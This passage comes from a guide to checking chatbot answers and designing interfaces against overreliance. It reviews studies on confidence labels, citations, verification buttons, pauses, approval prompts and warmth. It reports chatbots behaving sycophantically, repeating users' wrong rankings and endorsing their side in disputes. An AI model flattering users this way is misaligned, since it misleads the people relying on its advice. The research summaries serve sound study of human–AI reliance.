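He then writes on a piece of paper, "Keep taking it, because nobody told me to stop. 60% sure." Some evidence supports this step. Lee and colleagues cite a 2021 experiment in which cognitive forcing, such as making people wait for the AI's output, reduced overreliance more than simple explanations did. In *The Decision to Verify* (2026), a study of people who used a chatbot to search for information, even participants with little trust in the chatbot anchored their checking to its answer because they had seen it first.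 *Who Thinks First?* (2026) adds that people who delegate a question before forming their own view may lose the chance to think it through.

Other evidence suggests that working out an answer before consulting a chatbot offers limited protection. In *AI Makes You Smarter, But None The Wiser* (Fernandes, Villa and colleagues, 2024), 246 people solved twenty logic problems from the American law school admission test with help from GPT-4o. About a fifth said they used the chatbot to check answers they had worked out themselves. They did not clearly score higher, or judge their own performance more accurately, than people who relied on it heavily. The comparison is weak because people chose their own method and described it afterwards.

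Writing down an answer could also make the patient defend it against a better one. Recording his confidence as 60% is meant to remind him that he was never very sure. This part of the step is also based on argument.

### Asking the question

The patient does not show the chatbot his note. He tells it the name and dose of the medicine, the condition it treats, the operation and the type of anaesthetic. He then asks what determines whether someone in his position should continue, change or stop the medicine, and what his surgical team will need to know.

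Koyuturk, Guidotti and Ognibene (2026), in *The Hidden Cost of Contextual Sycophancy*, studied how a user's opinion affects the advice a chatbot gives. Sixty people ranked items for a survival task alone and then made a final ranking with an AI assistant. They did this before and after training in how to write prompts, which for some of them focused on sycophancy. The training improved the assistant's advice by making it less likely to repeat people's wrong rankings back to them, but errors in the conversation still spread. A user who has already revealed an opinion should therefore probably start a new conversation, though the experiment did not test this.

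If a chatbot tells a patient that people in his position usually continue their tablets, he can ask for its source and for the strongest case for stopping. The source gives him something to check, but he should not be more confident just because the chatbot cited one.

Doctors are vulnerable to this mistake too. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026) compared doctors' answers to medical cases with and without help from a language model. Doctors were more willing to accept the model's advice, good or bad, when it came with a citation. When a doctor's own answer was wrong and the model's was right, doctors adopted the model's answer 34% of the time without a citation and 77% with one. When the doctor was right and the model was wrong, doctors resisted the model's advice 92% of the time without a citation and 35% with one. The cited and uncited answers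 may have differed in other ways, so the citations may not explain the whole gap.

A language model can write a persuasive case for almost anything, so when the patient asks for the strongest case against the answer, a good case for stopping is only weak evidence that he should stop. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) notes earlier findings that explanations can fail to reduce overreliance and may worsen it by making users more confident in the system. The request is useful because it gives the patient a list of facts he may have overlooked. Here, the case for stopping mentions bleeding and other products that can affect it, and he remembers a herbal supplement that he had never thought of as a medicine. He can't tell whether it matters, but he now knows to ask about it.

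### Checking outside the conversation

A decisive claim is one that would change what the patient does. Here, it is the claim that he should take his tablet as usual before the operation, given his medical history. He doesn't need to check the rest of the reply.

He phones the surgical team, lists everything he takes, and asks what to do about each item. He doesn't begin with the chatbot's answer, because he wants theirs to be independent of it. If he can't reach them, he asks his pharmacist. If their instructions differ from the chatbot's, he follows theirs, since they can ask about his case and are responsible for their advice.

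People often check a chatbot's answers in ways that add little. In *The Decision to Verify*, 87% of participants used at least one fact-checking tool, but some used the same chatbot that had given them the information. Participants also agreed more often with a chatbot that had a warm manner, specifically when it was wrong.

In Lee and colleagues' survey, 114 people reported comparing AI output with outside sources, and 23 reported checking the references the AI gave. One nurse compared a leaflet ChatGPT had written for newly diagnosed diabetic patients with her hospital's guidelines. Because the survey relied on people's own accounts, it can't show how many errors these checks caught.

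If the patient checks the chatbot's answer against a web page, he should find out what others say about the page's publisher before he reads much of it. Professional fact-checkers call this lateral reading. A site called the Surgery Advice Centre might belong to a hospital or to a company that sells supplements, and its "About us" page is a poor way to find out which.

### Deciding, and keeping a record

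If nobody answers the phone on Monday evening, the patient should accept that he doesn't know and ring again in the morning. This is harder than it sounds, because people with access to AI became far less willing to say "I don't know" in experiments by Marcoccia and her colleagues. The advice to let oneself say it is based on argument rather than experiment, and it probably works better when people also plan a next step, such as another phone call.

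On Tuesday the surgical team tell him to keep taking the tablets. Suppose they add that, because of the supplement, he can either have the operation on Thursday with a slightly higher chance of bruising or wait two weeks. Both options are medically acceptable. He has to weigh the extra risk of bruising against two more weeks with a cyst that hurts when he leans back. The chatbot can help him list the considerations, but the choice is his, because it depends on how much each one matters to him. This step is based on reasoning alone, without empirical evidence.

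Finally, he writes one line about what happened: "Medicine before surgery. Chatbot said continue, team agreed. It raised supplements only when I asked for the other side." He needs a written record because people are poor judges of how well they have done with a chatbot's help. Fernandes and colleagues found that participants solved about 13 of the 20 problems but thought they had solved between 16 and 17. Their confidence averaged 82 out of 100 on problems they got right and 77 on those they got wrong, so it was little use as a warning of mistakes.

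Shaw and Nave's result with pay and immediate feedback indirectly supports keeping a record, although the patient gets feedback only on the answers he checks. He should write down both the checks that confirm the chatbot's answer and those that don't, or he will remember only its failures and trust it too little. A good record can justify fewer checks on low-stakes questions of the same kind, but not skipping the call about surgery.

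### The light version for recipes and emails

The full procedure might take twenty minutes. Someone who applied it to ten recipes and emails a day would spend more than three hours checking, and almost every check would find no faults or only faults that hardly mattered.

For such tasks, the user can ask, read the reply once, and use it. She needs the full procedure only if she probably wouldn't notice a mistake in time and it could hurt someone or be hard to undo. A cook following a chatbot's recipe will taste that a soup is too salty, but if a guest is allergic to nuts, she should check the ingredients on the packets. If the chatbot rewords an email, the user should read it once before sending it, in case the chatbot has changed a date or promised something she didn't intend.

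In Lee and colleagues' survey, 55 people said they hadn't thought critically about a task because it was trivial, such as writing a social media post or summarizing a meeting. They were probably right about most of these tasks, but a meeting summary can record a decision that nobody made, and colleagues may act on it months later. Users should therefore judge the stakes by how people will use the text.

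### Who is better protected

Lee and colleagues collected 936 examples of people using AI at work, and participants reported thinking critically in 59% of them. Participants also rated, on five-point scales, their confidence in the AI's ability to do the task, in their own ability to do it, and in their ability to evaluate the result. Each extra point of confidence in the AI was associated with about half the odds of critical thinking. Each extra point of confidence in their own ability was associated with about 30% higher odds, and in their ability to evaluate the result, about 36% higher odds. These figures were converted from the coefficients in the study's statistical model, in which general trust in AI had no significant link with critical thinking.

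The survey doesn't prove that confidence in AI makes people careless. Participants reported on their own thinking, and someone who asks ChatGPT to correct a few commas has good reason to be confident and to think little about it. The result is worrying only where the confidence is misplaced, which the survey couldn't measure.

Knowing how AI works doesn't seem to prevent misplaced confidence. Fernandes and colleagues found that people who rated their technical understanding of AI more highly tended to overestimate their scores more. The correlation was only about 0.2, which accounts for about 4% of the variation between people, but it appeared again in a second study that promised a bonus for accurate estimates. In that study, a group working without AI overestimated their scores by about four points, much like those who used it. The chatbot therefore raised people's scores without making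 them better judges of their own work, though it may not have made them worse. In HIIT's *AI use makes us overestimate our cognitive performance*, Robin Welsch, one of the researchers, suggests that AI literacy may be too technical to help people use AI well.

Expertise in the task offers some protection against wrong AI suggestions. In *AI Knows Best?* (2025), tutors and members of the public made decisions about tutoring with AI suggestions, some of them wrong. When the AI gave a wrong label without explanation, tutors were wrong 66% of the time and the public about 76%. When it gave written reasoning instead, the two groups no longer differed significantly.

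Practical training has worked better, at least for a few days. In *Teaching Students to Question the Machine*, Clerc, Abdelghani and colleagues (2026) gave French pupils aged 13 to 15 a two-hour workshop on how language models work and fail. The pupils also practised improving prompts and judging replies. Two days later, they solved six science problems with a chatbot, usually GPT-4o mini. Each problem came with a suggested prompt, and half of the prompts lacked important information.

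| | Workshop | No workshop |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted an incomplete prompt | 51.5% | 66.7% |
| Accepted a complete prompt | 74.4% | 79.2% |
| Asked a follow-up question after accepting an incomplete prompt | 59.2% | 27.9% |

The small difference on complete prompts could be due to chance. The workshop may therefore have made pupils more selective rather than suspicious of every prompt, but the statistical test of that difference was inconclusive. Pupils who attended also did modestly better on the problems.

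The main analysis included 116 pupils. Clerc and colleagues assigned whole classes according to the timetable, so the groups may have differed from the start, and 27 pupils who took the workshop missed the test. The study also didn't test whether pupils would check facts outside the chat. Pupils' descriptions of their own AI use did not reliably predict what they did, which is a reason for caution about *Train Yourself as an LLM* (2026), which recruited 313 American adults. People who played the role of a language model in training rated their own AI literacy higher afterwards than a control group did, but this doesn't show that they would resist bad advice.

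Warnings seem to change people's opinion of a chatbot more easily than they change its effect on them. *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026) reports an experiment in which 2,800 people discussed a personal dispute with a chatbot that treated their actions as justified. Some saw no label, and others saw a notice that the chatbot was not human, a warning about sycophancy, or a warning that also described the harm sycophancy can do. The labels changed how participants perceived the chatbot, but not its influence on how right they felt or whether they intended to repair the relationship.

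Warnings can also lower trust without helping people judge when to trust a chatbot. In *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"* (2026), people with health questions trusted AI less after reading about its risks, but on average they became no more confident about when to rely on it. Only those who knew more about AI became more confident in their decisions. Those who knew less also lost more trust, so a warning could lead them to reject good advice.

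*The Transparency Trap* (2026) suggests that disclaimers fail because people stop noticing a warning that appears under every answer, and because some may take it as a sign that the system is honest. A disclaimer under the patient's chat also would not have told him whom to ring.

### Keeping skills

A user who checks a chatbot's answers well today can still lose the ability to do the work without it. *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) tested this in school mathematics. PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning* reports that the trial ran in autumn 2023 with nearly 1,000 pupils at a large Turkish high school. The researchers randomised about fifty classes and held four 90-minute sessions.

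Some pupils practised with GPT Base, which resembled ordinary ChatGPT, and others with GPT Tutor, which had extra instructions designed to protect learning. Both ran on GPT-4, now an old model. The paper's abstract, under the earlier title *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, reports that GPT Base improved practice results by 48% and GPT Tutor by 127%. When the pupils later worked without AI, those who had used GPT Base did 17% worse than pupils who had never had access to it. GPT Tutor largely avoided this harm, but the abstract does not report a matching gain in unaided work.

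Bastani and colleagues think pupils used GPT Base as a "crutch". The pupils didn't notice the harm to their learning. Knowledge at Wharton's *Without Guardrails, Generative AI Can Harm Education* reports that those who used AI, even the high achievers, were too optimistic about how much they had learned.

Later studies suggest something similar. *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* (2025) tested people both during conversations with an AI and alone with new claims. The conversations reduced belief in false claims but built no lasting skill in recognising them. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* associates AI use with less learning in mathematics, but it was still awaiting peer review when FutureEd described it.

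These studies concern people who still had a skill to learn, and not every skill is worth keeping. An adult who lets a chatbot convert cups to grams loses little if she forgets how to do it. Losing a skill matters more when a person needs it to judge the chatbot's work or will have to work without the chatbot. Loss of skill among doctors matters for both reasons.

Lee and colleagues see a conflict between saving effort on easy tasks and being ready for hard ones. They cite Lisanne Bainbridge's 1983 argument about industrial machines, that automating routine work deprives people of the practice they need when something unusual happens. A person who thinks critically only when the stakes are high may therefore do it badly. One remedy is to choose a few skills worth keeping and practice them regularly without help. For example, someone who writes for a living could draft one letter a week alone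 and then ask the chatbot for criticism. The mathematics experiment supports practicing without help, but it doesn't show how much of this practice an adult needs.

### When errors are rare

A critic could object that nobody will keep all this up once chatbots are nearly always right. Suppose a user asks twenty high-stakes questions a year and checks every answer, and the chatbot gets 1% of them wrong. She will find an error about once in five years, and the chance that she finds none in her first four years is about 45%. She may well decide long before then that checking is a waste of time.

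The objection is valid if it is about reading every reply with suspicion. Few people can stay alert for a fault they almost never see, and the checking rule doesn't require them to when mistakes are rare and do little harm.

The procedure doesn't require constant vigilance. The user decides whether to check by judging the stakes before she sees the reply, so she doesn't have to sense that anything is wrong. Twenty five-minute checks a year take less than two hours. She may find it easier to keep checking if she thinks of it as insurance, which most people keep buying after years without a claim.

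That answers only part of the objection. Users have to recognise that the stakes are high, and the tenant who asked about her deposit didn't realise how much depended on one number. Users also need time and knowledge, which a personal procedure can't provide. In Lee and colleagues' survey, 44 people cited lack of time as a reason for not thinking critically, including a sales representative who risked losing their job if they missed a daily quota. Another 58 said they had difficulty inspecting the AI's answers, for instance because they didn't know the subject well enough.

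Other people can make some checks depend less on the user's memory and mood. A verification button in the chat window can make a check quicker, but the user still has to press it. A nurse who rings every patient two days before surgery to ask what they are taking would find out that this patient had skipped his tablet, even if he had never thought to check.

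## Showing uncertainty, sources and checks in the interface

The patient who skipped his tablet saw a confident answer and a link he didn't open. Nothing on the screen showed him that the answer depended on a medicine he hadn't named, or slowed him down. To address this, designers can display the model's confidence, show its sources or reasoning, add a button that checks the answer, or make the user wait. If the chatbot can take actions, they can make it ask for approval first. Such measures are useful if people reject more wrong answers without also rejecting more right ones, but some studies have tested only one of these effects.

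### Stating how sure the model is

A chatbot can express uncertainty in words, such as "I'm not sure, but I think it's thirty days", or the screen can show a figure, such as "80% sure", below the answer. Developers can get this figure from the model's own probabilities. On a multiple-choice question, they can measure the model's confidence in answer C by the probability it gives to "C" as the next piece of text. For other questions, they can show the model its own answer, ask whether it is true or false, and use the probability it gives to "true".

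A confidence figure shown with a chatbot's answers is calibrated if answers marked "80% sure" are right 80% of the time, and so on for other percentages. To be useful, the figure also has to be higher for right answers than for wrong ones. A chatbot that is right on 90% of housing questions could put "90% sure" under every answer and be perfectly calibrated, but a tenant couldn't tell from the figure which answers to check.

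In this invented example, an adviser at the tenants' advice centre asks a chatbot 100 deposit questions, each with $500 at stake. A check costs $10 and catches 80% of errors, so by the checking rule it is worth checking any answer with less than a 97.5% chance of being right. The screen marks 60 answers "99% sure" and 40 answers "80% sure". If the adviser believes the labels, she checks only the 40 marked "80% sure". The table adds the cost of her checks to the cost of the errors that get through.

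| | Checks only the "80% sure" answers | Checks all 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Both labels are accurate | $1,500 | $1,860 |
| "99% sure" answers are right only 90% of the time | $4,200 | $2,400 |

Accurate labels save her $360. In the second row, six wrong answers are labeled "99% sure" and she checks none of them. She would have done better without labels, because she would have checked everything.

*Too Sure for Our Own Good*, by Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues, tested how people use advice when the confidence attached to it does or doesn't match its accuracy. Each of 184 people answered 20 hard logic puzzles, saw advice from a scripted "AI" that was right on half of them, and could then change their answer. A note described the system as highly, moderately or slightly confident. On eight puzzles, confidence was high when the advice was right and low when it was wrong. On seven, this was reversed,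 and on the other five, confidence was moderate. The advice raised people's accuracy by 20 percentage points when the notes matched it and by two points when they were reversed.

Much of the harm came from notes that expressed too little confidence. Among people whose first answer was wrong, the odds of rejecting correct advice rather than accepting it were about six to one when the note expressed low confidence, and about one to two when it expressed high confidence. A provider that hedges every answer may therefore cause a good deal of under-reliance. No real model expresses high confidence whenever it is right and low confidence whenever it is wrong, so the 20-point gain is closer to an upper limit than to what a real system would achieve. Differences between the puzzles may also explain part of the gain, because everyone saw the matching notes on the same eight puzzles.

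Without a confidence figure, users have to judge from the prose how likely an answer is to be right. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) measured how well people do this. Participants saw answers from GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and GPT-4o, all now old models, with an explanation the model had written, and estimated how likely each answer was to be right. They overestimated the models' accuracy, and longer explanations made them more confident even when accuracy was no higher. In an example illustrating the method, the model assigned its own answer a probability of 46%, while the reader put it at 95%.

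In a second experiment, Steyvers and colleagues had the models begin their explanations with wording that expressed low, medium or high confidence. When the wording matched the probability the model assigned to its answer, people estimated its accuracy more closely and were better at telling right answers from wrong ones. The two experiments had 301 participants in total. The researchers chose questions from the whole range of model confidence, so the models were right on only 50% to 63% of them. The participants' high expectations would be less mistaken about a 2026 chatbot answering everyday questions.

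In 2024, Kim and colleagues tested answers that opened with phrases such as "I'm not sure, but..." *When Should I Trust This?* (Warren, Eser and colleagues, 2026) reports that these phrases changed how much people trusted the answers and how much they relied on them, but that the results depended heavily on the exact wording. So a designer can't assume that one hedge will work like another.

Users can also ask a chatbot how sure it is, but its reply is also generated text and may not match its internal probabilities. Steyvers and colleagues note that asking has proved less accurate than reading those probabilities directly. Carnegie Mellon University's *AI Chatbots Remain Overconfident* describes an older Gemini model that predicted it would get about 10 of 20 sketches right in a drawing game. It got fewer than one right on average, and afterwards estimated that it had got about 14.

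People even infer confidence from speed. For *Beliefs about accuracy shape confidence attributions to humans and artificial agents*, Colombatto and Fleming (2026) had 113 people watch another person and a robot decide which of two noisy images contained a faint pattern. Viewers rated faster choices as more confident, and speed affected their ratings of the robot more than their ratings of the person. They also rated the robot's confidence at 54 out of 100 and the person's at 46, although the two performed identically. Viewers again rated the robot as more confident when the task was a quiz about countries' populations, but not when it was to name the emotion on a face.

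None of these agents held a conversation. If the result extends to chatbots, an instant reply may seem more certain to users than one that takes ten seconds, even though the delay may reflect only the length of the reply or how busy the provider's servers are.

### Labels and percentages

Warren and colleagues compared several ways of displaying confidence and sources. Four of the six researchers did the work at Meta. The team interviewed eight AI users, surveyed 1,000, and in June 2025 ran an experiment with 5,151 American adults. Each participant saw one screenshot of a chatbot answering a question about a houseplant, a physics problem or the dose of a blood-pressure medicine. The researchers made half of the answers wrong. The wrong medical answer, for example, gave a starting dose five times too high.

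Participants saw one of five indicators, or none, below or within the answer. The indicators were a high or low confidence label, the same label in a chat bubble, a percentage (85% or 30%), icons of sources, and icons combined with wording such as "Plant experts agree on this approach". Participants then rated the answer and the chatbot, learned whether the answer was right, and rated the chatbot again.

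People rated the accuracy of right answers at an average of 3.78 on a scale from 1 to 5 and wrong answers at 3.63, so they could hardly tell them apart. Confidence indicators had an effect almost as large, with answers marked high-confidence averaging 3.77 and those marked low-confidence 3.62. This effect did not differ significantly between right and wrong answers. Indicators that were always correct would have roughly doubled the gap between right and wrong answers, to 0.3 points, and indicators that were always the wrong way round would have eliminated it.

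Once people learned whether the answer was right, the type of indicator no longer significantly affected their trust. Trust in a chatbot that had been wrong fell by about 1.4 points, and fell further if the indicator had shown high confidence. Warren and colleagues suggest that cautious indicators may therefore be preferable. But in the puzzle experiment by Fregosi and colleagues, low confidence led people to reject correct advice.

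The interviews help explain why the indicators had so little effect. Some people took a percentage to be the chance that the answer was right, while others thought it was the share of the answer that was accurate or came from the source. One believed that high confidence meant "you double-checked, you verified", so she didn't need to check. Someone who reads "85% sure" that way will check less. A designer could replace the bare figure with a sentence such as "About 85 in 100 answers like this one turn out to be right", if testing supports that figure.

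Participants in the experiment rated a single picture. They couldn't ask a question or open a source, and nothing depended on their ratings, so the study shows little about how people would use such indicators over months.

A more precise option is to highlight the doubtful words, such as "thirty days" in the tenant's answer. Warren and colleagues cite a study in which highlighting uncertain passages reduced overreliance but also made people reject more correct answers.

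### Sources

A link lets users compare an answer with something the chatbot didn't write. In *Signals, Evidence, and Context*, Biswas and Lin (2026) looked at how often real answers include links. They analysed 489,283 pairs, each a chatbot's answer and the user's next message. Users had shared the conversations publicly or agreed to their collection. Most of the conversations took place by July 2025, and some as late as October.

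In 368,644 of the pairs, the user was replying to a checkable claim or recommendation. Of the chatbot answers in those pairs, 31.9% appealed to research, experts or some other outside authority, but only 1.33% contained a web address. For example, "Under state law, your landlord has thirty days" appeals to the law and sounds well sourced, but it gives the tenant no link to open.

The true gap is probably smaller. Biswas and Lin detected appeals to authority by matching phrases, and about a third of the matches appeared to be mistaken when checked by hand, which would lower 31.9% to about 21%. The records had also lost some sources, so 1.33% is a poor estimate of how many links users saw. In the data from Perplexity, a chatbot built around web search, about 40% of the answers that seemed to cite something had no surviving link or source.

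Users questioned 28.7% of the checkable answers in their next message, either by asking for evidence or by disputing the answer. The remaining 71.3% counted as accepted, but this includes any users who opened a link or searched elsewhere before carrying on, so it doesn't measure blind acceptance. Questioning varied widely between conversations. In the most sceptical tenth of conversations with at least five checkable answers, users questioned about 71% or more of those answers. Hedging made little difference. Users were about 10% more likely to ask for evidence, relative to carrying on, after a hedged answer.

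A source's value depends on whether the user opens it. In a 2025 study by Kim and colleagues, summarised by Warren and colleagues, sources made people more confident in their own answers and seemed to make the chatbot's answers more credible. People who checked the sources became better at deciding when to rely on the chatbot, although they still accepted some wrong answers. Those who don't check may gain only the extra confidence, like the doctors who resisted wrong advice far less often when it carried a citation.

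Suppose, using invented figures, that users accept 60% of wrong answers that have no link, 80% of those with a link they don't open, and 20% of those with a link they do open. Adding links then reduces the number of wrong answers users accept only if they open more than a third of the links. According to research cited in *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding*, fewer than 1% of people who see one of Google's AI summaries click a link to verify it. Most of those searches probably mattered little, and people may open more links when their health or money is at stake.

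Citing sources may not prompt users to check a chatbot's answers. In *Determinants of Verification Behavior in Generative Search*, Knor, Reiss and colleagues showed 1,417 Germans AI answers about the 2024 European elections and asked which they would verify. Neither disclaimers nor cited sources significantly raised the chance that people chose to verify an answer, and highly credible sources lowered it. People mostly wanted to verify what they already doubted. It is reasonable to check less when a good source supports the claim, but a chatbot can cite a good source for a claim that the source doesn't contain.

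Designers can make that mismatch easier to see by quoting the relevant passage next to the claim. The people Warren and colleagues interviewed preferred this to a bare link because it took less effort. If the tenant's screen had shown "within 21 days" from the statute beside the chatbot's "thirty days", she could have noticed the conflict without clicking. The interface should copy the passage directly from the page, because the model could repeat its mistake if it rewrote the passage. *Un-trusting the Chat* (von Reeken, Salous and Abdenebaoui, 2025) describes a design workshop where experts also suggested colour-coding sources and showing how relevant each one is, but these remain proposals.

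### Explanations and visible reasoning

An explanation lets the user examine how the chatbot got its answer. In the screenshot experiment, the wrong answer to the physics problem included its working, which misstated Newton's second law as acceleration equals mass times force. Anyone who remembered the law could have caught the error. Yet people who saw a confidence indicator did not rate right and wrong answers significantly further apart for physics than for the other topics. Across the whole experiment, people thought the physics answers gave them the most help in judging accuracy.

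*Adjust for Trust* (Srinivasan and Thomason, 2026) tested how explanations affect decisions rather than ratings. Laypeople answered school science questions with two options, and doctors diagnosed invented patients. For each of 30 problems, participants gave their own answer, saw a simulated AI's choice and confidence, and made a final decision. They then learned the right answer and rated their trust in the AI from 0 to 10. Some groups also saw a short explanation by GPT-4o supporting the AI's choice, whether that choice was right or wrong.

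Showing the explanation every time gave no consistent benefit and made the doctors' decisions less accurate. Srinivasan and Thomason suspect that people stopped trusting the explanations after repeatedly seeing persuasive ones for wrong answers. In earlier experiments that they cite, people instead accepted plausible explanations without examining them.

*When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* points out that the intermediate steps many chatbots display may not match the process that produced the answer. Users often see only a summary by a smaller model, or a status word such as "evaluating". The paper argues that these displays can make people defer to a chatbot, depending on whether they also think it knows more than they do. It offers a conceptual argument for this, not experimental results.

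Real conversations show no consistent pattern either. Biswas and Lin used two collections of conversations to compare how often users disputed an answer with how often they asked for evidence. When the reasoning was visible, disputes were relatively more common in one collection, and requests for evidence were relatively more common in the other.

The paper on reasoning displays recommends discouraging people from asking models for reasons at all, which seems too strong. If a chatbot tells a tenant that her deadline is thirty days because her flat is outside the city, she has a specific fact to check and may see at once that it is wrong.

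### A button that checks the answer

A designer can give users a button that starts a check instead of expecting them to find and read a source. Liao and Sundar, in *Chat but Verify*, tested the idea on 477 people, who thought they were helping to try out an AI health assistant. Each person sent it one question, and it always replied with misinformation. McVerry (2026), in *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find*, gives as an example the false claim that ginger can treat cancer more effectively than chemotherapy.

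Liao and Sundar gave some participants no way to verify the assistant's replies. Others saw a small warning icon, had a button they could press to see whether evidence supported the reply, or had to press that button to continue. The icon alone didn't lower trust, which fell only among people who pressed the button. When pressing it was optional, nearly half did.

Those who chose to press the button may have been more sceptical to begin with, so we can't attribute all of their lower trust to the check. Every reply in the experiment was false, so it also can't show how the button affects trust in true replies. A button that raised people's trust in true replies would be better than one that only made them suspicious.

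The benefit also depends on what the button does. If half of users press it and the check catches 80% of errors, it stops at most 40% of errors. If the button only sends the answer back to the same model, the check might catch 20%, and the button would stop 10%. Users who see a green tick from this weak check may also skip the phone call that would have caught the mistake. Making the check compulsory raises its use to 100%, but if the chatbot is right 95% of the time, 19 of every 20 checks will find nothing wrong.

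### Making people pause

Designers can also build cognitive forcing into the interface, as Buçinca and colleagues did in the 2021 experiment with compulsory waits. A chatbot could hide its answer until users have typed their own, or show the answer but disable the "Send" button for ten seconds.

Srinivasan and Thomason tried a ten-second pause on the science questions. Whenever a participant's trust in the AI was above 8 out of 10, the screen showed the advice with a request to consider it carefully, and blocked the final answer until the time was up. With the pause, participants relied less on wrong advice and made more accurate decisions. They may also have rejected right advice more often, but any such increase was smaller than the fall in overreliance. Each group had only about 30 people.

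They also tried delaying the advice when trust was low, with the message "The AI is thinking...". The AI was not doing any extra work, and the message made little difference. Designers have good reason to avoid this trick anyway, because it misleads users about how the chatbot reached its answer.

Asking people to answer first doesn't prevent over-trust by itself. Everyone in these experiments, and in the puzzle experiment by Fregosi and colleagues, answered before seeing the advice. Doctors still switched to 26% of the AI's wrong diagnoses when their trust was high.

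A pause delays every user, including the large majority who got a right answer. Suppose a chatbot is right on 95 of 100 questions, and a ten-second pause lowers the share of wrong answers that people accept from 80% to 60%. Over those 100 questions, the pause prevents one mistake and adds nearly 17 minutes of waiting. Preventing that mistake is worth the wait for questions about deposits, but not for film recommendations. If the pause also makes people reject another 2% of the right answers, they lose about two right answers for every mistake it prevents.

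A pause on every reply would also be annoying, and people might spend it looking at another tab. Pauses make more sense at particular moments, such as when the user is about to submit a legal claim or has asked about stopping a medicine. An on-screen question such as "What is the medicine called?" would have helped the patient more than a ten-second wait, because it would have shown him what was missing.

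### Adapting to the user's trust

A warning that helps a trusting user can mislead a suspicious one. Srinivasan and Thomason found that doctors accepted 26% of wrong diagnoses when their trust was high, compared with 8% when it was lower. They rejected 68% of correct diagnoses when their trust was low, compared with 40% otherwise. The researchers therefore changed what the AI showed according to each person's latest trust rating. The AI added an explanation supporting its choice if the rating was 4 or below, and one or two reasons why the choice might be wrong if it was 9 or 10.

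When trust was low, the supporting explanations reduced under-reliance by 13% to 31%, depending on the task and the AI. When trust was high, counter-explanations reduced over-reliance by 10% to 23%. Final decisions became more accurate in both cases, and using both kinds of explanation worked better than using either alone. Showing either kind all the time was less helpful. Srinivasan and Thomason report that the findings also held when a real language model replaced the simulated AI.

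The supporting explanations probably made people more selective rather than simply persuading doubters to agree. The largest gains came with an overconfident version of the AI that was right 64% of the time, while laypeople working alone were right 67% of the time. If their errors were independent, the AI would have been right in slightly fewer than half of their disagreements, so accepting its advice indiscriminately would not have helped.

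Using this in a chatbot is much harder. Participants rated their trust after every problem, which few users would tolerate. Srinivasan and Thomason tried to infer trust from how people interacted with the AI, but couldn't identify moments of high and low trust accurately enough. Participants also learned the right answer each time, so they could base their trust on the AI's record. The tenant had no such record to judge by in March, before day thirty had passed.

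Another risk of the method is that providers who earn money from use have an incentive to argue with distrustful users more than with trusting ones. Users are right to distrust a chatbot that is bad at a task. Before anyone adopts the method, an outside tester should confirm that it reduces both kinds of error for the chatbot and questions it will be used with.

### Asking before acting

A chatbot that can send emails, buy things or delete files can ask for approval before each action, showing the user a short description with buttons marked "Allow" and "Deny". This request is meant to keep the chatbot on the drafting rung of the ladder of authority, since a person reviews each action before it takes effect. If the user presses "Allow" without reading, the chatbot is in practice on the top rung, where it acts by itself.

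Providers can count how often users press "Allow", but a high approval rate doesn't show whether they read the requests. Suppose the chatbot at the advice centre makes 200 requests in a week, and two of them are mistakes. An adviser who reads every request and stops both mistakes approves 99% of them, while one who approves everything without reading it approves 100%. The centre would learn more by planting an occasional harmless mistake among the requests, as it can among draft replies.

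Reading all 200 requests properly, at thirty seconds each, takes 100 minutes a week. Most people would soon skim, for the same reason that operators learn to ignore an alarm that is nearly always false. The centre could let the chatbot look up files and save drafts freely, and require approval only for payments and for messages that leave the office. If that leaves 20 requests, reading them takes ten minutes. The extra freedom does little harm as long as someone can undo what the chatbot did.

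The prompt should also show what the user is approving. If a chatbot drafts an email threatening a landlord with legal action, a tenant who sees only "Send email to landlord?" could approve it without knowing about the threat, so the prompt should include the recipient and the full text. For some actions, a fixed limit is safer than a prompt. For example, a $50 weekly spending limit holds even if the user approves every purchase.

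### How the measures compare

The table summarises the measures. Most of the evidence comes from short experiments, many of which used scripted advice or older models. The entries for approval prompts are based only on argument.

| Measure | Effect on wrong advice | Effect on right advice | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence that matches accuracy | People reject more of it | People accept more of it | Developers must test it, and users interpret percentages differently |
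| Stated confidence that doesn't match | People accept more when it sounds sure | People reject more when it sounds unsure | Can be worse than showing nothing |
| Confidence labels and source icons | Small effect on ratings | Small effect on ratings | Some users take a label as proof of a check |
| Linked sources | People who open them judge better, while those who don't may accept more | Often more acceptance | Time to read, and false reassurance if nobody does |
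| Explanations shown every time | Can increase acceptance | Mixed | Reading time; doctors' accuracy fell in one test |
| Button to verify | Less trust among people who press it | Not tested by Liao and Sundar | A click and a wait, and about half skip it when it is optional |
| Ten-second pause when trust is high | Less acceptance | Any extra rejection was smaller than the gain | Delay and annoyance, mostly on answers that were right |
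| Explanations that adapt to trust | Less acceptance when trust is high | More acceptance when trust is low | Requires knowing the user's trust, and a provider could misuse it |
| Approval prompts | Stop a mistaken action only if the user reads them | Delay sound actions, and users may deny some | Attention, which runs out as prompts multiply |

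## Designing the chatbot's manner and training

Providers can change the chatbot's words as well as its interface. The quickest way is to write a system prompt, a set of instructions that the model receives before every conversation, such as "Ask where the user lives before answering legal questions." In post-training, developers change the model itself by showing it examples of good replies or rewarding it for the replies they prefer. Developers also choose the tests that a model must pass before release, and they tend to improve whatever those tests measure.

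Any of these changes can make the answers better or worse, and can also make people more willing to accept the same answers. Warmth seems to have both effects.

### Warmth

In a study from May 2026, *The Decision to Verify*, 199 people answered six hard factual questions, such as which animals other than primates were the first to recognise themselves in a mirror. A chatbot running GPT-4.1 answered three of them correctly and three incorrectly. Some participants used a neutral version of the chatbot, and others used a warm one that gave the same facts with emojis, opened with "Amazing question!" and offered to explore the topic together.

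Warmth made no significant difference to whether people checked the chatbot's answers. But when the chatbot was wrong, people's odds of giving its answer were about twice as high with the warm version (converted from the study's statistical model). The paper stresses that this effect was significant only for wrong answers. For right answers, however, the odds were about 1.9 times as high and only just short of significance, so warmth probably made people more likely to agree with the chatbot in general. It didn't significantly reduce the number of questions they got right, perhaps because some of the people it swayed would otherwise have chosen a different wrong answer.

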